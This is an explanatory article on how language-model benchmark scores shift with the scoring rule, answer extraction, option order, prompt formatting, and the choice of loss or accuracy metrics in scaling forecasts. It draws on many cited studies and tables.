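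If we compare only the probabilities of the answer letters, the model is right, because B gets 0.25 and A gets 0.20. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "The", perhaps followed by "Earth's gravity". A person would accept that answer, but a program that checks for the letter B gives it no credit.

To score the full answers, the program adds up the negative log-likelihoods of each answer's letter and words, then picks the answer with the lowest total. B's letter adds 2 bits and each of its six words adds about 0.32, for a total of 3.93. A's letter adds slightly more, 2.32 bits, but only one word follows it, so A's total is 3.32. The program therefore picks A, and the model is marked wrong.

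Dividing by length removes the advantage of short answers, but here it corrects too much. C has the lowest penalty per token because its twelve easily predicted words lower the average, even though its letter is unlikely. Without C, dividing by tokens would have picked B. Dividing by characters, including spaces and punctuation, picks B by a small margin. For plain English text, this is the same as dividing by bytes, the correction that lm-eval now reports. The full-answer rule can therefore choose A with no length correction, C when dividing by tokens, or B when dividing by characters.

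### What each rule rewards

Comparing only the four letters helps a model that would have said something else, and Hugging Face worried that it helps weaker models too much. It also requires the model to link an answer to its letter, a skill that has little to do with the subject of the exam. Biderman and colleagues tried both letter scoring and the "cloze" format on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the cloze format, the model never sees the options, and the program scores each answer text as a continuation of the question. Falcon-7B scored 25.9% with letters and 40.2% with cloze, so its low letter score doesn't show that it knew no science. Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for cloze. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a documented standard that uses cloze for smaller base models and letters for larger ones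 that can use them.

Having the model generate its answer is closest to what a user gets, but it also tests whether the model follows the required format. Mai and Liang reported in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that Anthropic's Claude 3 replied to HELM's standard MMLU prompt in complete sentences. They had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter, so Claude's prompt was no longer the same as the other models'.

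Full-answer scoring requires neither letters nor obedience, but wording and length affect it. The 2021 work on competing wordings by Holtzman and colleagues contains a large test of the possible corrections. They used prompts without listed options and compared the raw probability of each answer, the average log-probability per token, and the answer's probability divided by its probability without the question. These are three of their results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights:

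| Benchmark | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Each rule gives the highest score on at least one benchmark. The third did so on most of the benchmarks tested, but using it everywhere would have put GPT-3's HellaSwag score 24 points below its best.

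OpenBookQA shows why the correction can matter so much. When Holtzman and colleagues ignored the question and picked the option that was most probable as text, they scored 10.6%, less than half of what guessing would give. The correct options tend to be unusual phrases, so raw probability is biased against them.

They also tested whether competition between wordings was the cause. COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects, gives a statement and two possible explanations. They scored the statement after each explanation instead of scoring the explanations. This compared the probability of one fixed string in two contexts, so different wordings couldn't compete, and all the scoring methods did well.

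### First tokens and written answers

Chat training makes letter scoring less reliable, because a chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. To measure how often this matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter. For each question, they compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply, which they identified with a trained classifier.

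| Model | Different choice | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the smallest Llama, the two methods gave different answers to more than half of the questions. In the Mistral 7B row, the two accuracies are nearly equal even though the methods disagreed on about one question in seven, because the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the average. Similar accuracies therefore don't show that two methods measure the same thing.

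The written answer isn't always the better evidence of a model's knowledge. When Wang and colleagues scored the text of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers, the model failed the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU completely because it refused every question, apparently as a result of its safety training. Its first-token probabilities still yielded choices. Those choices might be the better measure of the knowledge stored in the weights, but someone deciding whether to give students the chatbot would want to count the refusals.

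A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that altering the questions also changed written answers less than first-token choices. The two were about equally stable only in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its written answers.

### The order of the options

Even when evaluators agree to score by letter, the score depends on the position of the correct answers. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) moved the correct option to the same position in every MMLU question and retested 11 models without solved examples. Llama 2 7B scored 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D, compared with 41.8% in the original order. Yi-34B, the strongest of the 11, varied less, between 66.2% and 78.1%. A model that favours one letter scores higher when that letter is always right, without knowing more. These results show how much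 of the ordinary score can come from favouring certain letters or positions.

Simply shuffling the answer options also changed the ranking. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this in three subjects, which they had checked for options such as "all of the above", Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth. The three subjects together contain only a few hundred questions, so some of the smaller moves may be chance. On the full exam, changes such as replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols or using cloze scoring moved models by up to eight places, but removing the subject line from the instructions hardly changed the ranking. This is further evidence that the prompt details in the LLaMA episode mattered less than the scoring rule.

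Cloze scoring nearly eliminated the preference for certain positions, because the prompt doesn't list the options, but accuracy was usually poor. Alzahrani and colleagues recommended a compromise in which the prompt lists the options and the program scores their texts, normalised for length. This is close to the rule that lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points. The compromise reduced the position bias, but they acknowledged that rankings still weren't fully stable.

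### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

All three families of rules remain in use. Mai and Liang moved HELM to generated letters partly because companies such as Anthropic don't provide token probabilities. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, compared letter probabilities so that answer length would not matter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked length-normalised answer texts for open-weight models but had closed models generate their answers. Comparing the two groups on that benchmark therefore mixes differences between the models with differences between the rules.

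Generation has become the more natural choice with models that reason before answering. If the prompt tells a model to think first, its next token begins an explanation, so the probabilities of the answer letters at that point can't show which answer it will reach. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) describes scoring at once and scoring after free reasoning as querying "two different conditional events".

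Generated answers need software that finds the choice in the text, and that software can make mistakes. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) first checks whether the reply begins with a valid letter. Taken literally, it would read a reply that starts with "Because" as the answer B. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same saved answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, while a looser search for phrases like "the answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up an intermediate result. A limit on reply length can lower the score even more. The model scored 0.08% with at most 8 tokens per reply and 93.2% with at most 1,024.

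*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model to extract the answer from each reply. This model is told not to solve the question itself, and it flags replies that contain no clear choice or several conflicting ones. The paper reports the share of valid answers separately, which at least distinguishes format failures from wrong answers.

The mismatch that Wang and colleagues found still occurs in newer open models, though its size varies widely. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Two methods that used generated answers, and one that used letter probabilities after a plain prompt, gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. Using letter probabilities after a chat template, which marks whose turn it is in a conversation, gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The model didn't reliably put its answer letter at the position being scored. The corresponding gap was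 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Verma didn't establish why the gaps differ.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Each prompt quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The permitted numbers together typically had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring program rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and returned a forecast that looked normal.

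Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored an average of 0.49 at separating the questions a reader model got right from those it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. They recommend adding up the probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, which takes almost no extra computing and needs no answer key. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the score is useless. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but comparing the two still gave a good indication of whether an answer was correct.

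Developers who train small models still depend on probability scoring, since such models often can't follow instructions well enough to generate an answer. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six Norwegian models with 2 billion weights each that differed only in their training text. Two reasonable evaluation setups gave opposite rankings for 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models. The training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, so a developer's choice of data for a larger model could have depended on the setup. The setups differed in several ways besides cloze or letter scoring, including how they averaged the tasks.

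To choose between setups, Qian and colleagues looked for scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. Cloze scoring did best for the small models, while letter scoring became more competitive in models with 7 billion weights or more. A score could meet all three criteria and still measure something other than what the developer wanted.

A more radical remedy is to remove the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* shows that the options alone can help a model find the answer. After training on other questions' options, a small model picked the right MMLU answer 39% of the time without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. The paper also compares several scoring methods with a reliable check of a model's free answers to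 difficult mathematics problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with that check and 1 is perfect agreement, ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and cloze scoring 0.07, while a small model that compared each free answer with a reference scored 0.97. Most of the errors under multiple choice came from giving the model credit for problems it could not solve without the options.

Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20% across the models tested, and some models changed rank. But many exam questions make no sense without their options, or have several correct answers. Removing those questions cut the two benchmarks to less than half their size and left a larger share of science and mathematics, so the new versions don't cover part of what the original exams did.

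## Why accuracy is harder to predict than the log-likelihood it is computed from

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers try out ideas on small models and extrapolate. This works well for loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law as developers add weights, training text or compute. Accuracy on a benchmark often follows no such curve, even when the evaluation harness calculates it from the same probabilities.

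### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point in the calculation where the predictability disappears. They studied multiple-choice questions that the harness scores by the probabilities of the answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. The harness computes the log-likelihood of the correct choice.
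2. It takes the exponential, which gives that choice's probability among all possible texts.
3. It divides this by the total probability of the listed choices, which gives the correct choice's share.
4. It awards a mark if that share is the largest.

Only the last two steps involve the wrong choices. Suppose a small model and a larger one from the same family answer the same question:

| | Small model | Larger model |
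|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct choice | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Probabilities of the wrong choices | 0.015, 0.010, 0.005 | 0.035, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct choice | −5.64 bits | −5.06 bits |
| Share of the correct choice | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct choice 1.5 times the probability that the smaller model does, so it does better at the first two steps. But it also more than doubles the probability of one wrong choice, so the correct choice's share falls and the larger model's answer is marked wrong.

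Even a perfect forecast of the correct choice's probability would not have predicted this. Knowing that choice's share of the total probability given to all the choices helps more, but it doesn't always determine whether the model is right. The model is always right if the share is above 0.5 and, with four choices, always wrong if it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong choices. With a share of 0.4, the model is right if the three wrong choices have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has 0.6.

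To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues ran five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks. The models within a family differ in size, amount of training text, or both. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For each question, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between compute and the score at each step. A correlation of 1 means every increase in compute improved the score on that question.

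On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step didn't change the correlations, because taking an exponential doesn't alter the order of the models. At the third step only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and at the fourth the correlations fell further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

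Part of the last drop comes from scoring one question at a time. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the correlation between compute and score is just 0.58, even though the score never falls as compute increases. This doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

A smoother metric doesn't solve the problem either. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. In the example, the small model scores 0.50 and the larger one 0.60, so the larger model still looks worse. In the experiment, the Brier score correlated with compute about as weakly as the share did.

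A forecast of accuracy has to account for the wrong choices, because their probability tends to rise along with that of the correct choice, presumably because larger models put more probability on plausible answers in general. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong choice separately, but for any given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Their correlations describe models that already existed, and they didn't test any forecasts.

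One might expect such accidents to cancel out over a thousand questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they need not. If the correct choice had a share of 0.4 on every question, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. But a benchmark's overall accuracy can still have a smooth trend of its own, and there is good evidence that it often does. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted this formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

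−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the benchmark. The formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss gave worse forecasts, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to the errors of the two fits compounding.

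Accuracy on a whole benchmark can be fairly predictable even when the answers to single questions are not. However, the fit used only models that scored at least five points above guessing, so it doesn't help predict accuracy on a task that every small model fails.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent abilities* are the best-known case where results from small models gave no sign of what larger models could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined them as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolation. If dangerous abilities could appear this way, testing small models would not be much of a safeguard.

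*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps in accuracy mostly come from the metric. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is marked correct with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
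|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The third column falls steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 has a 92% chance of scoring zero, so it looks as if it can't do the task. Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as the three researchers acknowledge, so the formula is only approximate.

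They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact match jumped at the largest sizes when the answers were four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, insertions and deletions needed to reach the right answer, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also reviewed the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice mark.

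Critics have questioned whether the smooth metric measures the same ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. The survey also criticises the formula that the 2023 paper used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

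In the 2022 paper, the jump appeared under every metric available for three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, including metrics such as BLEU that give partial credit for shared words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because partial credit for shared words need not rise in proportion to the number of correct tokens.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a kind of jump that remains even with a smoother metric. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At each size, they varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the task and a group that mostly could not. As size increased, the proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common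 result jumped from failure to success.

They found a similar split in a real language model. They replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random ones and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored close to 0% because they didn't give valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. The log-likelihoods also fell into two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split. Developers usually train only one model at each large size, so an apparent jump between sizes may be partly due to luck.

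Exact match can hide real progress, so a jump in it is poor evidence that an ability appeared suddenly. But someone who needs the right sum gets little from a model that gets three of four digits correct, so for that person a jump in exact match is a real jump in usefulness.

### Models with the same loss

Accuracy is easier to predict from a model's loss than from its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Models with equal loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, and the weakest correlation, on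 MMLU, was −0.804.

Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on a different combination of size and amount of text, mostly fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time can thus match a large one trained briefly, which loss reflects but the number of weights does not.

The same experiment also supports the view that some jumps are real. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues tried two continuous metrics on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but until then it got no better than 0.75, the value for a model that gives all four choices the same probability. Someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had nothing to extrapolate from.

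*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds to the case for loss. It plots benchmark results against bits per byte on held-out text for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and the models fall on a single curve. For GSM8K and other hard tasks, however, it plots the bits per byte of the correct answer, so that part of the comparison is between one loss and another. The average accuracy on five easier benchmarks also follows a single curve.

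These results hold for similar models. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers or training text. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained 85 networks with different tokenizers and found at best a weak relation between bits per byte and accuracy.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee that two models will do equally well after more training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing words in sentences generated by a known grammar. They trained one model normally and another of the same size with an extra objective, designed to make it less useful for later tasks without changing its loss. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover grammatical information from each model's internal representations.

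| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row is an imaginary model that looks up the true probability of every missing word. No model can have a lower loss, but this one did worst on both tasks. The first two models are so close to the lowest possible loss that they give nearly the same predictions on such text, so they would not necessarily answer prompts differently. They differ in what further training could build on.

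That difference matters because developers nearly always train a model further before releasing it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found the same difference in more ordinary language models. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and its usual value is 0.1. For a model with a billion weights and a long training run, 0.1 gave a loss of 2.6088 (a perplexity of 13.6). The loss rose to 2.6208 (13.7) with a value of 0.3 and to 2.7064 (15.0) with 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, both models with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss.

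Han and colleagues still found that lower loss tended to go with better results. They compared at most ten models in each group, none with more than 4 billion weights, and they say a clearly lower loss may matter more for very large models trained for a long time. Loss is therefore still useful, but their result is a reason not to choose between similar models by loss alone.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) partly explains, in theory, why a model's loss can be a poor guide to its success after further training or repeated sampling. Both methods can succeed if the model assigns good answers enough probability for them to appear among its samples. The paper calls this property coverage, and it can be good even when the total loss over a long answer is large.

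### Bits per byte on the correct answers

Developers who want a smooth metric for a particular skill can measure loss on a benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared this loss, in bits per byte, with the usual scores, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests.

The main measure is the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average score. If models score between 20% and 30% with an average of 25%, the signal is 0.4. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the noise is 0.04 and the ratio is 10.

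They also ran two tests. In the first, they trained models on 25 collections of text and checked how often a pair of collections ranked in the same order with 150-million-weight models as with billion-weight models. In the second, they used models with up to a billion weights to forecast the score of a 13-billion-weight model. In each pair of figures below, the usual score comes first and bits per byte second.

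| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs in the same order | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

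On GSM8K, choosing training text by the small models' accuracy was no better than chance. Using bits per byte instead made this selection useful, because bits per byte can improve before a model can solve a single problem. Across all 30 benchmarks, it improved the ordering of pairs in 90% of cases and the forecasts in 73%. The exceptions include SQuAD and Jeopardy, where the usual scores already separated the models well and bits per byte made the forecasts much worse.

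Heineman and colleagues' ordering test uses the same metric for the small models and the large ones. The 95% for MBPP therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't mean that the chosen text will lead to more working programs, because the table doesn't show that bits per byte predicts accuracy.

Bits per byte also ignores the probabilities of the wrong choices, which affect accuracy. Suppose two models each give the correct choice a probability of 0.030, but one gives the strongest wrong choice 0.020 and the other gives it 0.035. They have the same bits per byte, but only the first model is scored as correct. Bits per byte still depends on wording, as in the Canberra example, so a model gets a worse score if it prefers a different working program to the reference one, or just different variable names.

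Bits per byte on correct answers is therefore a good way to compare training recipes while the models are too weak to score on the real task. It can't be used to determine how many problems the finished model will solve, so developers still have to measure accuracy or forecast it.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, forecast accuracy by making the benchmark easier instead of changing the metric. One of their methods puts the first part of a worked solution into the prompt, and another shows the solution with some of its words hidden. A third adds a stronger model's logits, multiplied by the hint level H, to those of the model under test, so that H = 0 is the original test.

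They tried this on Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10²² operations scored almost nothing on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one curve relating accuracy to both compute and hint level, then read off the accuracy at a hint level of zero.

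The third method, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted the largest model's accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints from worked solutions cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. All three methods require either worked solutions or a stronger model, so they are hardest to apply to abilities that no existing model has and for which nobody has written solutions.

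## Prompt formatting and accuracy swings of up to 76 points

Three programs gave LLaMA-65B different MMLU scores, and the small differences between their prompts seemed to matter much less than their scoring rules. On other tasks, prompt formatting can matter a great deal. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a task on which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters.

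### Formats with the same meaning

Each prompt in these tests contained an instruction, a few solved examples and a question. Sclar and colleagues divided its format into labels such as "Passage", a separator after each label, the text that follows, and the spacing between fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style, such as A, B, C or I, II, III.

Under the paper's definition, two formats are equivalent if they have the same labels in the same arrangement. They may differ in capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering, but if one changes "Passage" to "Text", they are no longer equivalent. The definition also rules out some unnatural layouts, such as a line break between a label and its text when the fields themselves share a line.

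Each row below compares two equivalent formats. The dots stand for the question or answer text, and the slash stands for a line break.

| Task | One format | Accuracy | Another format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of stereotype in a passage | `passage:… / answer:…` | 4.3% | `passage … / answer …` | 82.6% |
| Task 904 | `input:: … / output:: …` | 41.8% | `input::… / output::…` | 61.6% |
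| Task 322 | `COMMENT: … ANSWER: …` | 61.4% | `comment: … answer: …` | 71.4% |

The stereotype task has four categories, so 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model presumably kept choosing a category that was rarely correct. Most changes of this sort have a much smaller effect. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes at random, 11% of them moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

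### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 answers for each model and task. FormatSpread, a program by Sclar and colleagues, searches for the best and worst formats using a fixed number of answers. The spread is the difference in accuracy between those two formats.

The program uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing what to test when trials are limited. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracies, which at first centers on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. The program soon stops testing formats that do badly. It uses half its allotted tests to look for the best format, then reuses those results when looking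 for the worst.

This method came within 1 point of the true spread using 51,200 answers. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats, at 160 questions each, gave an estimate that was off by 4 points.

A simpler search would improve one format through a series of small changes, but that works only if accuracy changes fairly smoothly from one format to the next. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in about a third of the chains, which is the share a random order would give.

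### Typical and extreme spreads

The main experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Scoring treated the most probable valid answer as the model's choice, except with GPT-3.5, whose full probabilities were not available.

| Models | Formats tried per task | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models | 10 | 7.5 points | over 70 points |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 320 | 17.1 points | 87.6 points |
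| GPT-3.5 | 320 | 6.4 points | 56.2 points |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because trying more formats can only widen the gap between best and worst. If ten formats were equally good and their errors were unrelated, chance alone would separate the best and worst by about 5 points on 1,000 questions. The formats shared the same questions, so chance probably contributed less than that, but a spread of 7.5 points is much weaker evidence that formatting matters than one of 76.

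Prompt formatting also affected the accuracy of larger models and of Falcon-7B-Instruct, which had extra training in following instructions. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied less on the typical task, but still varied by at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks.

The prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time.

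Giving every model the same well-chosen format doesn't solve this. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and chance would give 50%. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models and found that the best templates often failed to carry over even within a family. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets. Voronov and colleagues suggest averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised average accuracy and made it depend less on which templates were chosen. But that measures a system that runs every question several times, and most users ask only once.

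### One hundred templates on MMLU

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates each. Accuracy averaged over the 57 subjects varied fairly little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the spread averaged around 10 points for most models.

The two results are consistent because a template that helps in one subject may hurt in another, which cancels out much of the effect in the overall average. The choice of template therefore matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is good at law than to one who wants a single MMLU score. But an average subject has only about 250 questions, so some templates probably ranked best or worst within a subject by chance.

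Most evaluators don't have the budget to run a full benchmark with 100 prompt templates. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from about as many answers as two full runs produce. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is 2,000 answers, which PromptEval spreads evenly so that each template gets 20 questions. A plain average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 11 points when accuracy is near 50%, and a template that happened to get hard questions would score too low.

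PromptEval corrects for this with a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ measures how favorable template i is, and βⱼ measures how difficult question j is. With a template of θ = 0.5, the model has a 73% chance of answering an easy question (β = −0.5) correctly and a 27% chance of answering a hard one (β = 1.5) correctly. The program fits these numbers to the 2,000 answers, uses them to predict the 98,000 missing ones, and combines the real and predicted answers into a score for each template. Better versions also describe each template by its features, such as whether it contains colons, so that results from one template help predict those from similar ones.

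The estimates are better for the median template than for the best and worst templates, which take more answers to estimate well. The basic formula assumes that a template's advantage is the same on every question. If a template helps with some questions and hurts with others, the method can still estimate its average accuracy but won't predict individual answers well.

### Rigid scoring as an explanation

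In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with the usual rules where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the reference. The usual rule for multiple-choice questions was to compare the log-likelihoods of the options, which they could do only for the four open models.

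The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge. Under the usual rule, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, but that is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.

They also measured how well the rankings of the models agreed between templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

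| Benchmark | Models | Agreement, usual rule | Agreement, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the usual rule already recognized equivalent expressions well, and the judge changed almost nothing, which supports their explanation. On GPQA Diamond, the judge helped, but the rankings still changed considerably. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers agreement only to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means larger changes.

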